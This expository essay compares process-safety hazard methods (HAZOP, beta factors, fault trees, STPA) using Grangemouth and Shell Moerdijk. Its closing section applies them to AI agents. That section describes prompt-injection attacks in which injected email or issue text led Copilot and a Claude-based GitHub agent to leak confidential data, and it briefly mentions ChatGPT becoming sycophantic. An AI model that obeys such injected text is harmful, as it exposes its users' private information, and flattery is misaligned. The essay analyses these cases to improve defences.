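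The value of β matters a great deal, and for years the oil and gas industry estimated it mainly from expert judgement and nuclear data. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and, with help from operating staff, sorted the failures into independent and dependent ones. They suggested a β of 11% for relief valves, 15% for gas detectors and for process transmitters (which send readings to the control system), and 20% for fire dampers. A standard handbook from 2013 had used 5% to 7% for the same equipment. With β at 15%, the joint rate in the example is 0.015 a year, or once in 67 years.

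Installations varied widely around these averages. Some had no shared failures for certain types of equipment, while others had a great many. The figure for fire dampers is based on only 44 dangerous failures. The handbook's 2021 edition, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), updated the values again with more operating experience.

The beta factor is also of limited help with cross-node hazards. Hauge and colleagues counted shared failures only among components of the same group, such as two gas detectors. Their values don't apply to a pump in one node and an alarm in another that draw power from the same switchboard, which is the kind of pair a node-by-node study is most likely to examine separately.

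Human errors can share a cause too. The Process Improvement Institute says that fatigue across a site can make errors 20 times more likely, so two errors that look independent become 400 times more likely to occur together. It gives no source for the factor of 20, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figure. Suppose each of two startup tasks goes wrong 1% of the time with a rested crew and 20% of the time with an exhausted one, and that the crew is exhausted in one startup out of ten. Each error then occurs in 2.9% of startups. An analyst who assumed the errors were independent would square this and expect both in 0.08% of startups. They actually occur together in 0.41%, about five times as often, because both are more likely when the crew is exhausted. Shared training, a shared procedure, or a single model running several AI agents can link errors in the same way.

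### Does guarding against single failures cover the pairs?

Baybutt (2013), in *Treatment of multiple failures in process hazard analysis*, argues that teams that ignore multiple failures may miss important scenarios and underestimate risks. Primatech's *Multiple Failures in PHA* summarises the case with an example of two distillation columns, each with its own level controller. If both controllers fail at once, more liquid than expected enters the overhead system, which handles what leaves the tops of the columns and may have been built to cope with only one failure.

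Suppose one engineer entered the wrong set point, the level that a controller tries to maintain, in both controllers. More reliable controllers would not help, because they would still maintain the wrong level. Similarly, more reliable relief valves would not protect a vessel with two of them if dirt plugged both inlets. Primatech concludes that dependent failures can be as likely as single ones, because they reduce to a single failure.

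This is true if the joint failure is compared with the shared cause. If the engineer makes such an error once in 20 years, both controllers go wrong once in 20 years. But each controller also fails for reasons of its own, so a joint failure is usually rarer than a failure of either one. With β at 0.05, joint failures are one-twentieth as frequent as failures of a given controller, but still far more frequent than the coincidence formula gives.

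Baybutt returned to the subject in a 2015 critique of HAZOP. Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* lists weaknesses that include the treatment of multiple, compound and repeated deviations, and the false sense of security that a HAZOP's apparent structure can give.

The opposing argument is that measures against single failures also protect against pairs. The Process Improvement Institute thinks a reactor with enough safeguards against too much catalyst, and enough against a failed agitator, very likely has plenty for the rare occasion when both happen. That is why the industry adopted the rule, although the institute thinks others have overpromoted it. Primatech accepts part of this, since preventing either failure helps prevent the pair. But the safeguards must also handle both failures at once, and the shared cause must not disable them.

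The same consultancy describes an accident that the safeguards did not prevent. In 2008, during a startup at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, the residue treater received feed that was too concentrated, and the operators had not filled it with solvent beforehand. Someone had left a temperature interlock bypassed, and the relief valve was too small for the runaway reaction, so the vessel exploded. According to the Process Improvement Institute, the hazard study had covered continuous operation, in which concentrated feed and missing solvent did not seem credible together, so nobody had sized the relief valve for that combination. There had been no HAZOP of the startup procedure.

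Fault tree analysis can test the argument for a particular piece of equipment. The analyst works back from the accident, joining events with OR gates, where any one event is enough, and AND gates, where all are necessary. For example, a vessel like the one in UDT's article receives gas from two high-pressure supplies, each through a regulator that reduces the pressure. The designers sized the vessel's relief valve for one failed regulator, not two.

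Suppose each regulator fails open 0.1 times a year and takes four hours to make safe. The relief valve fails to open one time in a hundred. The regulators are the same model and handle the same dirty gas, so assume a β of 0.05. The vessel can then exceed its safe pressure in three ways, joined by an OR gate:

| Way to exceed the safe pressure | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator fails open and the relief valve does not open | 2 × 0.095 × 0.01 | 0.0019 |
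| Both regulators fail open by coincidence | 0.095 × 0.095 × 8/8,760 | 0.000008 |
| Both regulators fail open from a shared cause | 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Total | | 0.0069 |

The double jeopardy rule works for the middle row, which adds almost nothing to the total. But a team that also used it to dismiss the shared cause would miss 72% of the risk. A relief valve large enough for both supplies would reduce the total to about 0.002 a year, because the vessel would then be in danger only if the valve failed too.

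With these numbers, single and joint failures contribute equally to the risk when β is about 2%. At higher values, joint failures contribute more. At lower values, guarding against single failures deals with most of the risk. The layout can matter even more than β. In a variant that UDT describes, one controller operates both valves, so a single fault opens them both. At 0.1 a year, such faults would be 20 times as frequent as the shared failures in the table.

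*Instrument Reliability of Safety Controls, Alarms, and Interlocks* applies the same approach to a control valve and its bypass. The 2016 conference paper compares seven combinations of valve failure and bypass position to decide when a double jeopardy scenario becomes credible. A fault tree works well here because an analyst has already identified the equipment. It is less reliable if the analyst has overlooked a shared cause. Without the third row, the table would still look complete, but its total would be less than a third of the true figure.

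### When a whole service fails

Many shared causes come from plant-wide services, such as electricity, cooling water, steam and compressed air for instruments. Roche, Dupont and Summers (2018), in *Beyond HAZOP*, point out that companies often divide a large plant between several hazard studies for reasons that have little to do with engineering, such as who manages each unit or how long a study would take. Important common-cause scenarios can then get "lost in the clutter". The conference version of *Beyond HAZOP* (2018) names three types that teams commonly miss: concurrent safe states, global loss of service and transference of risk. Its summary doesn't define them, so the explanations below use the terms' ordinary meanings.

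Concurrent safe states arise when several units protect themselves at once and their combined responses create a new hazard. The later journal version calls them "multiple automated system actions". For example, five units might each release 40 tonnes of gas an hour to a shared flare when they shut down. The flare can burn 100 tonnes an hour, which is enough for any two units, and each unit's worksheet correctly lists it as a safeguard. But if a power cut shuts down all five, they send it 200 tonnes an hour. At Milford Haven, two sections of the plant similarly relied on the flare system at the same time.

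A global loss of service is the failure of something that many nodes need. One happened on 29 May 2000 at BP's complex at Grangemouth in Scotland, which included an oil refinery and several chemical plants. HSE's *Major Incident Investigation Report* (2003) traces it to an underground power cable that an air-powered digging tool had probably damaged around 18 April. Water got into the cable and weakened its insulation, and about six weeks later a current of about 3,000 amps escaped to earth.

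A circuit breaker at the local substation should have disconnected that cable, leaving two others to supply the refinery. But two small pieces of plastic, cut from cable ties, had disabled the relay that should have triggered the breaker. Technicians may have inserted them during a test and forgotten them, possibly as long ago as the 1980s. Breakers further up the network cleared the fault instead, and the whole north side of the complex lost power.

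The refinery and the northern chemical plants shut down. The south side still had electricity, but it relied on the north for cooling water, feedstock and the steam that its flares needed to work properly. Operators eventually had to shut down plants there too, but nobody was hurt.

The strict version of the double jeopardy rule would not exclude this scenario, because both failures were hidden, but a careless use of the rule would, because the cable and the relay failed independently. By the coincidence formula, the blackout was as likely as the cable fault if the plastic was in place for years, because the relay would not have stopped any similar fault in that time from blacking out the north side.

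Transference of risk occurs when an action that protects one part of a plant moves the danger to another. This happened at Grangemouth after the power cut. Plants that were shutting down sent extra water to the drains while the drainage pumps had no electricity, and the water flooded tunnels that carried steam pipes under a public road. To let people inspect the pipes safely, staff closed a steam trap, a device that drains condensed water from a steam line, and nobody reopened it. With the trap closed, water collected in the steam main and trapped a pocket of steam. On 7 June the pocket collapsed, and the pressure surge burst the 18-inch main beside the road.

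The power cut also shut down the refinery's catalytic cracker. During the restart on 10 June, a pipe connection failed and caused a serious fire. HSE attributes the failure to an incorrect fitting, poor support and the stress of frequent restarts. The power cut made another restart necessary but did not create these faults.

HSE had surveyed 100 chemical companies in 1992 and 1993, after a major power loss at another site. Most saw power cuts as a matter of quality, production and profit, not safety. After Grangemouth, HSE warned the industry that disruption to steam, electricity and similar services can lead to a major accident.

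### Global nodes

A team can look for such scenarios within the ordinary HAZOP procedure by adding a global node for each service. It applies guidewords to the service as it would to a pipe, so "no electric power" becomes a deviation, and the consequences column covers every unit that stops. The Process Improvement Institute gives the example of two electric pumps that feed a high-pressure cracking unit. If one stops, the plant loses production, but if both stop, hot oil at 1,500 pounds per square inch could flow back towards a feed tank at a tenth of that pressure. A team that considers random failures may list each pump as a safeguard for the other. Once the team records the cause as "power loss", it can see that neither pump is a safeguard and that one needs a different driver or a separate supply.

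Primatech also recommends global nodes for external events such as floods and for issues that come up in many nodes, including human factors and building location. NOPSEMA lets operators group facility-wide hazards in a similar way, but asks them to consider especially vulnerable equipment separately. NOPSEMA also suggests asking whether each section could interact with anything next to it, upstream or downstream of it, or supplied by the same service, which adds one question per section instead of requiring the team to examine thousands of pairs.

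Partial failures are harder to cover. At Grangemouth, the south side kept running for a time without some of what it needed from the north, whereas a row for "no electric power" suggests that everything stops together. A plant with ten switchboards has 1,023 possible combinations of dead boards, which is too many to discuss, though most would need several independent faults. The team can work from the electrical drawing and ask, for each board, what stops if it fails and what else stops if its breaker does not open when it should. These two questions take 20 rows, and the second would have led to the Grangemouth scenario. UDT's list of shared causes suggests doing the same for instrument air and for the electronic cards that connect several instruments to the control system.

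Global nodes work best for services that appear on a drawing. A set-point error, a tired crew or a bad batch of spare parts can affect just as many nodes, but drawings don't show these shared causes. A rule can sometimes stop such a cause from affecting several nodes, even if nobody has predicted the accident. According to the Process Improvement Institute, airliners used to lose several engines on one flight because the same mechanic had repeated a mistake on each engine. American regulators responded by requiring airlines to stagger the maintenance, and nuclear plants now stagger maintenance too.

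### Testing combinations of settings

The number of possible combinations also grows rapidly in software, but software engineers, unlike a HAZOP team, can run the system. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied how many conditions must hold together to trigger a software failure. Research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, grew out of a 2001 paper on medical devices. The failures in that paper involved between one and four variables, according to NIST's *Our Research Program*. An early NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, found a maximum of four to six in six data sets and called the evidence "certainly not conclusive". Later work covered thousands of failure reports and found no more than six.

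NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes the interaction rule, under which one or two factors cause most failures and progressively fewer failures require three or more. If no failure involves more than six factors, testers can expect to find nearly all failures by testing combinations of up to six.

They can also test many combinations at once. Testing every combination of three settings, each of which can be 0 or 1, takes eight runs. But the four runs 000, 011, 101 and 110 include every pair of values for every pair of settings. Such a set of tests is called a covering array, and the reduction in runs grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten of these settings have 1,024 possible combinations, but six runs are enough to cover all the pairs.

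In principle, a covering array could test every pair of the invented plant's 1,200 deviations in 14 runs, but each run would contain about 600 deviations at once. The plant would fail immediately, and nobody could tell which pair was responsible. Covering arrays are efficient because each run combines many settings, which is acceptable when every setting is a normal choice, such as a language or a screen size. They are therefore more useful for operating modes and control software than for searching through a plant's failures.

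The limit of six may not apply to accidents either. H2Tools counts up to seven failures in the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, where toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant, although some were not independent. Well-protected plants tend to have accidents like this because several safeguards must fail before anyone is harmed. NIST's figures count the conditions that trigger a software fault, rather than the failures that lead to an accident. They also come from failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed, so they may leave out some of the most complicated ones. NIST says the method cannot guarantee finding every defect.

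*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* recommends measuring the share of two-way and three-way combinations that a set of tests has covered, since the rest of the system's behaviour remains unknown. HAZOP teams could report a similar figure without running any tests. A team that examined every pair of deviations within each of the 60 nodes, which is more than most teams do, would have covered 1.6% of the pairs in the plant. Few of the other pairs would matter, but readers of the worksheets could see from the figure how much the team left to judgement.

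AI agents suit combinatorial testing better than plants do, because developers can run them thousands of times in a test environment. A covering array could vary which tools are available, whether the memory is empty or full, and which permissions the user has granted. Testers would need to repeat each run, because the same agent can act differently on the same input. The text the agent reads is harder to include, since it doesn't come in a short list of values.

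## Hazards that arise when every part works as designed

The accidents described so far all involved a part that had failed or been disabled, such as a stuck valve, a damaged cable or a bypassed interlock. A system can also become dangerous while every part works as designed, because two of the designers' aims conflict in a situation that nobody considered.

Suppose a valve controls the gas outlet of a vessel that also holds liquid. The valve must close when the liquid level gets too high, to protect the flare, which should burn only gas. It must also stay open whenever gas is forming inside, to protect the vessel. Both requirements are reasonable, and the valve could pass a separate test of each, but neither position is safe if the level is high while gas is forming. A more reliable valve would not help, because it would still move to whichever position its designers had chosen.

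A conflict of this kind, which guidewords do little to reveal, contributed to an explosion in the Netherlands in 2014.

### The Shell Moerdijk explosion

On the evening of 3 June 2014, two explosions and a large fire destroyed part of a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk. They threw debris up to 800 metres and injured two people working nearby. The official account is *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015) by the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid (Dutch Safety Board), which investigates serious accidents independently.

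The unit that exploded had two reactors filled with catalyst pellets. Each reactor emptied into a separator, a vessel that divides liquid from gas. Gas from the first separator went to the second reactor, and gas from the second separator went to the flare.

Workers had just replaced the catalyst, and the operators were warming the unit before restarting production. They circulated ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, over the catalyst pellets, with nitrogen to help spread the liquid evenly. Shell believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst, but a reaction began at about 90°C and released heat. The flowing liquid carried heat away from the wet pellets, while dry patches kept getting hotter until, at about 180°C, a further reaction began to produce gas. The reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect these hot spots.

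A protection system closed the gas outlet of the second separator whenever the vessel was 87% full, to keep liquid out of the flare. When the level fell again, the outlet stayed shut until an operator reset the system. It closed twice that evening:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:56 | Operators start heating the ethylbenzene |
| 21:28 | They add more heat because the unit is warming too slowly |
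| 21:47 | The level in the second separator is too high; the gas outlet closes |
| 22:05 | The level has fallen far enough to allow a reset |
| 22:06 | The operator resets the system |
| 22:16 | The level is too high again; the outlet closes |
| 22:26 | The level has fallen far enough to allow a reset, but nobody resets the system |
| 22:47 | The pressure starts to rise very fast |
| 22:48:03 | An alarm reports a pressure of 12 bar |
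| 22:48:26 | The second reactor explodes, followed about 20 seconds later by the first separator |

The outlet was therefore shut for the last 32 minutes, and for nearly 22 of those minutes the level was low enough to reopen it. The investigators could not establish why the operator reset the system the first time but not the second.

### What the closed outlet did

In the usual short account, the protection system trapped the gas from the reaction until the reactor burst. *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure* (Marsh, 2023) describes the accident this way and lists the design of the automatic closure among the root causes. The official report supports this account, but the closed outlet also did harm in a less obvious way.

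For most of the 32 minutes, the pressure rose because nitrogen was still flowing into the unit and could not get out. It levelled off at the pressure of the nitrogen supply, about 7 to 8 bar. This was harmless in itself, since the reactors normally ran at about 25 bar and the relief valves opened at 31 bar. But once the pressures were equal, the nitrogen stopped flowing. Its flow had slightly cooled the dry patches, where there was hardly any liquid to cool them. Closing the outlet therefore removed some of the cooling before there was much reaction gas to trap.

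The reaction produced most of its gas in the last two minutes. The pressure rose from about 7 bar to beyond the reactor's limit, which was at least 93 bar. The relief valves could not release the gas fast enough because the designers had sized them for a faulty hydrogen valve, not a runaway reaction.

It is uncertain whether an open outlet would have prevented the explosion. Shell's investigation lists the closed outlet only as a possible contributor. The unit also had a manual system for releasing pressure in an emergency, and the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid thinks using it would probably have made no difference. But that system was designed to release pressure over half an hour, so this is weak evidence about what the normal outlet could have done.

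A similar runaway in 2010 at a Shell plant in Nanhai, China, reached more than 685°C without an explosion. The gas outlet there had also closed, but it was reopened in time. Nanhai also differed in that the circulation pump failed, which cut off the supply of ethylbenzene, and nitrogen could still reach both reactors. The operators had also circulated the liquid for six hours before heating it, so the pellets were wetter. Any of these differences could have prevented an explosion.

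### Which parts met their design intent

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses Moerdijk as a leading example of an accident without component failures. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, she points out that no physical safeguard failed until the vessels burst. The level protection closed the outlet when it should have, and the relief valves were too small for a reaction nobody had expected.

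The catalyst met its specification too. In 1977 Shell heated ethylbenzene to 130°C with the catalyst it used at the time and found no reaction. It later approved another manufacturer's catalyst. In 2011 that manufacturer changed its production process, and the content of chromium(VI) compounds, which supply oxygen for the first reaction, rose from 0.1–0.2% to as much as 5%. This was within the limits agreed with Shell, so the manufacturer did not draw attention to it, although the safety data sheet showed the change. In 2014 Shell assumed that the new version would behave like the old one and did not test it with ethylbenzene.

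But the unit was not run entirely as originally designed. The designers had specified 475 kilograms of nitrogen an hour, and the unit was receiving about 240. After the accident, Shell calculated that it had needed about 1,700. The designers had wanted the unit to warm by 30°C an hour, but the operators agreed on 50°C, and the reactors warmed by nearly 70°C.

A HAZOP team could have found these deviations by applying LESS to the nitrogen flow and MORE to the heating rate, but only if it had the original design data. The operators' instructions no longer included either limit, partly because Shell had tried to shorten them. A team working from the 2014 instructions would have had no required nitrogen flow to apply LESS to.

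Moerdijk is therefore a mixed case. Several deviations helped to start the reaction, and a safeguard that was working correctly made it more dangerous.

### How a worksheet could miss the conflict

Nobody knows what a HAZOP of the warm-up would have found, because Shell reviewed the unit's design in 1997 with a different method, called a Desk Safety Review. That review covered production and the preparation of the catalyst with hydrogen, but not the warm-up that came before, because Shell did not consider that step dangerous.

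If a HAZOP team had examined the warm-up while sharing Shell's belief about ethylbenzene, it would have written that "more level" in the second separator could send liquid to the flare, and that the outlet closes automatically to prevent this. For "no gas flow to the flare", it would have listed the same closure as a cause, and the consequence as a rise in pressure to 7 or 8 bar, which the vessels could easily withstand.

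So the team could have noticed the closed outlet and still recorded it as harmless, which would have been reasonable if nothing in the reactors could produce gas. The guideword AS WELL AS might have led someone to ask whether anything besides heating could happen during the warm-up, but the team would then have needed a chemist who doubted a belief that Shell had held since 1977.

A defender of HAZOP could reply that the design intent can cover interactions as well as individual parts, as it does for the feed line in the standard's example. If the intent for the gas outlet had been "carry gas away whenever the reactors are being heated", a closed outlet would have been a deviation with an obvious cause.

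This is a good reply, and it shows that HAZOP can find a conflict once somebody has written down the requirement that a part might violate. Nobody had done that at Moerdijk, and HAZOP has no step for working out such requirements. The team takes the design intent from the designers, who may have overlooked the same interaction.

### Leveson's criticism of failure-based analysis

Leveson argues that older safety engineering methods assume that accidents come from failed components, or from deviations that make components fail. Engineers therefore add spare equipment, safety margins and successive barriers. These measures work well against parts that break, but they don't help when a part works as specified but the specification is wrong.

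Software is the clearest example. A program does not wear out, and it usually causes harm by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. The developers may have misunderstood the equipment it controls or not provided for every state the equipment can be in. At Moerdijk, the designers had set up the control system for normal production, so it gave the operators little help during the warm-up, when they most needed it. Changes to ChatGPT in 2025 similarly combined to make it too eager to please, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

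Leveson applies the same reasoning to people. The Moerdijk operators added heat, let alarms continue and left the outlet shut. Most of these actions made sense given the operators' experience and beliefs, though they are easy to call human error. The operators had never restarted this unit after a catalyst change, they knew from earlier restarts at the plant that levels would fluctuate and set off alarms, and they believed that no dangerous reaction was possible. Telling them to be more careful would therefore not have removed the problem.

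The argument works best against methods that look only for broken parts. It applies less well to HAZOP, which Leveson calls "very powerful" because it examines deviations as well as failures. Good HAZOP teams also discuss software, procedures and confusing displays.

Leveson also believes that accidents caused by interactions between working parts are becoming more common. She supports this with well-known disasters, including Bhopal, the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion and Fukushima, rather than a count of accidents over time. Broken equipment contributed to some of these disasters, such as Texas City, where alarms and level sensors were not working. The examples show that component failures don't fully explain major accidents, but not that the share of accidents without failures is growing.

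Some specialists in process safety accept the main point. In *HAZOP*, Pasman and Rogers call HAZOP the most important tool for identifying process risks, but they say Leveson's approach can uncover coincidences and faulty interactions between components that work perfectly. This was their judgement in a review of ways to improve HAZOP, not the result of a test.

### STPA in four steps

Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. Equipment, software and people have to keep the system out of dangerous states, and an accident means their control was inadequate, whether or not anything broke. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure based on this idea. It is common in aviation, defence and the car industry, but less so in process plants. Researchers have begun to apply it to AI systems.

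The basic unit is the control loop, in which a controller (a person or a program) acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using its process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. If that model is wrong, the controller can follow its instructions perfectly and still do something dangerous.

The protection system at Moerdijk is small enough to show how the four steps work. This is a simplified illustration, made with knowledge of the accident.

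The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, injuries and the destruction of the plant. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. This example needs only two hazards, which are liquid entering the flare and pressure in the unit exceeding what the vessels can withstand. The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint, so the system must keep liquid out of the flare and keep the pressure within limits. This puts the two constraints side by side, whereas a HAZOP team might discuss them on different days.

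The analysts draw the control structure, which shows the controllers, what each can do and what information each receives. The protection system can close the gas outlet, and its only input is the liquid level. The control room operator can reset the protection system, adjust the flows and ask a colleague outside to open the steam valve for more heat. The operator can see the levels, flows, pressures and a few temperatures.

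The drawing shows that a controller with no information about pressure can shut the main route for releasing it. A full analysis would also include managers and regulators. In a separate study of the accident, Leveson treats a regulator's oversight, like a valve, as a control that can be badly designed or poorly enforced.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each control action and ask when it would create a hazard. They usually consider four possibilities: the controller does not act, it acts when it should not, it acts at the wrong time, or the action lasts too long or stops too soon. For closing the gas outlet, this gives:

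| Possibility | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No action | The outlet stays open when the level is too high | Liquid enters the flare |
| Action when it is unsafe | The outlet closes while gas is forming in the reactors | Pressure exceeds the limit |
| Wrong time | The outlet closes after liquid has already reached it | Liquid enters the flare |
| Wrong duration | The outlet stays closed after the level has fallen | Pressure exceeds the limit |

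A HAZOP team would readily think of the hazard in the "no action" row, because the protection system has failed. In the rows about unsafe action and wrong duration, the protection system works as designed. The analysts find these hazards because the method requires them to ask when a correct action would be dangerous.

Finally, the analysts identify **loss scenarios**, the ways each unsafe action could come about. The outlet might stay closed because the protection system requires a manual reset and the operator doesn't notice that a reset is possible. The operator might be busy with other alarms, or might think that a closed outlet doesn't matter. The pressure alarm would not help in time, because it was set at 12 bar and nitrogen alone could raise the pressure to only 7 or 8 bar.

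Engineers can then use the scenarios to identify changes to the design. For example, the control system could stop the heating whenever the outlet is closed, or sound an alarm if the outlet stays closed after the level has fallen. Engineers could make either change without knowing that ethylbenzene reacts with the catalyst.

But the company would still have to think the changes were worth making. Analysts who were sure that no gas could form might have dismissed the same two rows of the table, just as a HAZOP team might have dismissed the closed outlet. STPA gives a team a more direct reason to question that assumption, but it can't provide the knowledge of chemistry that the team lacks.

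The method also takes work, because every control action needs its own list. A plant with 200 control actions would have 800 combinations of action and possibility, even before the analysts considered how the answers depend on the state of the process. This is still far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of pairs of deviations in a plant with 60 nodes. But if the analysts leave a controller or a piece of feedback out of their drawing of the control structure, they may not examine the interactions that involve it.

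### The fertiliser plant comparison

The Moerdijk accident can illustrate how STPA works, but an analysis made after an accident can't show that the method would have found the problem beforehand. A better test is to apply HAZOP and STPA to the same system and compare the results. According to Leveson, very few scientific comparisons exist, and the most useful is Jamal and colleagues' 2022 study of a fertiliser plant.

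The chosen system removes carbon dioxide from a gas stream, using both automatic and human controls. A qualified HAZOP team had studied it before it went into operation. The team's leaders had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results for omissions. The team produced 436 actions, mostly about interlocks, alarms, control actions and procedures.

The plant had a hydrogen fire after it started up. One contributing factor was that the valve supplying seal gas stayed open when the methanator shut down automatically. (A methanator is a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane, and seal gas keeps process gas from leaking out of machinery.) The valve had not failed, because nobody had specified that it should close. None of the HAZOP team's 436 actions dealt with this missing requirement.

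A separate team then applied STPA to the same system. Its members had more than ten years of experience with the method but knew the plant less well than the HAZOP team. They used only information available before the plant started up, and they did not know about the fire. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time, yet it identified the causes of the incident and the corrective actions that the plant later needed.

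Both methods found ordinary physical problems, such as blocked or failed valves. The HAZOP did not adequately cover missing or unsafe logic in the automatic controls, missing feedback, or interactions between controllers. In one example, the same situation triggers an automatic shutdown downstream and, at the same moment, leads an operator to open a valve. In another, an automatic trip works in all but one case, and that exception is likely to confuse operators who have learned to rely on the trip.

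This is useful evidence because the HAZOP team was well qualified, so poor execution doesn't obviously explain what it missed. The seal gas valve is also a good example of a hazard without a deviation, since it stayed open as designed.

However, the comparison covers one system in one plant, and the choice of plant favoured STPA because the researchers already knew that the HAZOP had missed something important. Suppose each method independently found 90% of serious hazards. If researchers tested STPA only on hazards that HAZOP had missed, it would find 90% of them and seem the better method, even though HAZOP would do just as well on hazards that STPA had missed. A second HAZOP by a different team might also have found the valve. A fairer test would apply both methods before a plant starts up and then record which incidents each had predicted.

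Because the STPA analysis came after the fire, anyone who knew about the fire and answered the team's specific questions about the system could have given hints unintentionally. Restricting the team to earlier documents reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The people reporting the result also have an interest in it. Leveson created STPA, and John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with her, appears to have co-written the study.

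The difference in effort is hard to interpret because the HAZOP team produced 436 actions covering every kind of deviation, and spent some of its time on physical hazards that STPA may have treated more briefly. Leveson's account omits the number of STPA recommendations and the number of the HAZOP team's valid findings that the STPA team missed. Without those figures, the study is much stronger evidence for using STPA alongside HAZOP than for replacing one with the other.

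Leveson criticises most other published comparisons because they often involve very simple systems and tend to match HAZOP experts against people who are new to STPA and apply it badly. The objection is fair, but it resembles the defence practitioners offer when a HAZOP misses something, that the team was at fault and not the method. An analyst who accepts this explanation for one method should accept it for the other. A method that only experts can use well is also less practical for a company that must train its own staff.

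It is also an open question whether STPA costs less than HAZOP. Leveson reports that STPA has been cheaper than other standard techniques in other industries, especially once analysts have experience with it. But she says that comparisons with HAZOP are still needed, and that STPA may benefit from additions designed for process plants.

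## Tools that are safe alone and dangerous together

At Moerdijk, a protection system did what its designers intended and made a runaway reaction more dangerous. An AI agent's tools can also work as intended and be dangerous in combination. A hypothetical office assistant might have one tool that reads incoming mail, one that searches the company's private files, and one that sends messages. An employee might ask it to summarise the morning's mail, find last year's contract or answer a customer. Each tool does one simple job, so a HAZOP would naturally treat each as a node.

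### A HAZOP of the office assistant

A team that examined the tools one at a time might write these rows:

| | Read mail | Search private files | Send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design intent | Give the model the text of each message, unchanged | Return matching files that the employee may open | Deliver the model's text to the address it supplies |
| Guideword | AS WELL AS | MORE | OTHER THAN |
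| Deviation | A message contains an instruction to the agent as well as its ordinary content | The search returns more files than the task needs | The message goes to the wrong person |
| Cause | Somebody outside the company wrote the instruction | The query was too broad | The model chose the wrong address |
| Consequence | The agent may follow the instruction | The model reads text it did not need | One person receives a message meant for another |
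| Safeguards | Training of the model; a filter on incoming mail | The employee already has access to the files | A record of sent messages |

A team that had never heard of prompt injection could find it by applying the HAZOP guide word AS WELL AS to a message and asking what else the message might contain.

The team also has to judge how serious the deviation is, which depends on what other tools the assistant has. If the assistant can only read mail, an injected instruction can spoil a summary. If it can also search the private files, the instruction can make it load confidential text into the context window, but only the employee sees the result. If it can send messages as well, it can pass that text to whoever wrote the instruction. The deviation, cause and safeguards in the first column are the same in all three cases.

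A competent team would probably notice this if it reviewed all three tools together, but it is harder to notice when the tools are added at different times. Suppose the company installs mail reading and file search in March, and the team rates injected instructions as a nuisance. In June somebody adds the message tool. The June review covers only the new tool, whose worst deviation seems to be a misdirected message, and the March rating stays unchanged. Under the 2016 standard the team should reopen the March row, but somebody first has to realise that a tool for sending messages changes the severity of a hazard in reading them.

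### Pipes and text

An engineer can describe what a pipe carries with a few variables, such as flow, pressure and temperature, and set a permitted range for each. Text has no such ranges, and the same sentence can be information to one reader and a command to another. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) attributes this weakness to language models following instructions written in ordinary language, which is also what makes them useful.

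Engineers can also rely on conservation laws. A mass balance, for example, would have revealed the blocked debutaniser at Milford Haven. There is no equivalent check for information, because a confidential file stays where it was when an agent copies it into a message. The company could log every time the agent opens a file, but opening files is part of the agent's job.

A pipe's route is fixed on a drawing, but an agent chooses its sequence of tool calls as it works, and any tool's output can influence any later call. An agent with 20 tools can make 8,000 different chains of three calls (20 × 20 × 20, counting order and allowing repeats). At a minute each, a team could discuss them all in 133 hours. Discussing the roughly 10¹³ chains of ten calls would take about 20 million years. Most chains are pointless, as are most of the 708,000 cross-node pairs in the invented plant, but nobody can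 mark the dangerous ones on a drawing in advance.

The low odds of two independent deviations coinciding are also less protection here, because an attacker can use one injected instruction to tell the agent to search the files and then send what it finds.

### Two leaks through working parts

Researchers have demonstrated such leaks in widely used products. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. More than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024. Aim Labs, a security research group, discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately.

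An outsider sent an employee an email that contained hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, so both entered the same context window. The instructions caused Copilot to include an image in its answer and to write confidential details into the image's web address. The employee's program then loaded the image without the employee clicking on anything, and the request carried the details to the outsider's server.

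Copilot could not send email on its own, so a HAZOP of its tools might have found ways for private data to enter the context window but none for it to leave. The data could leave through the program that displayed the answer, because such programs normally load pictures. An analyst who omitted that program from the drawing would have had no node for it.

Microsoft had safeguards at several stages. A filter looked for injected instructions, another removed outside links from answers, and the display could load images only from approved sites. The attack got past all of them. One of the approved sites was a Microsoft service that could fetch content from unapproved sites, so it relayed the request to the outsider.

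Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against a real victim. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak from a production system. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a case, because Willison lists similar demonstrations against other companies' products going back to April 2023.

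The second leak involved GitHub, where developers store software projects in public or private repositories. GitHub offers a connector that lets an agent work with a user's repositories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools to agents. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how private information could leak through this connector.

Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. In the demonstration, which used an account the researchers had set up for the test, a stranger's issue contained an injected instruction. The owner asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the instruction, opened the owner's private repositories and copied details from them into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read them. The details included the names of private projects,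 the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

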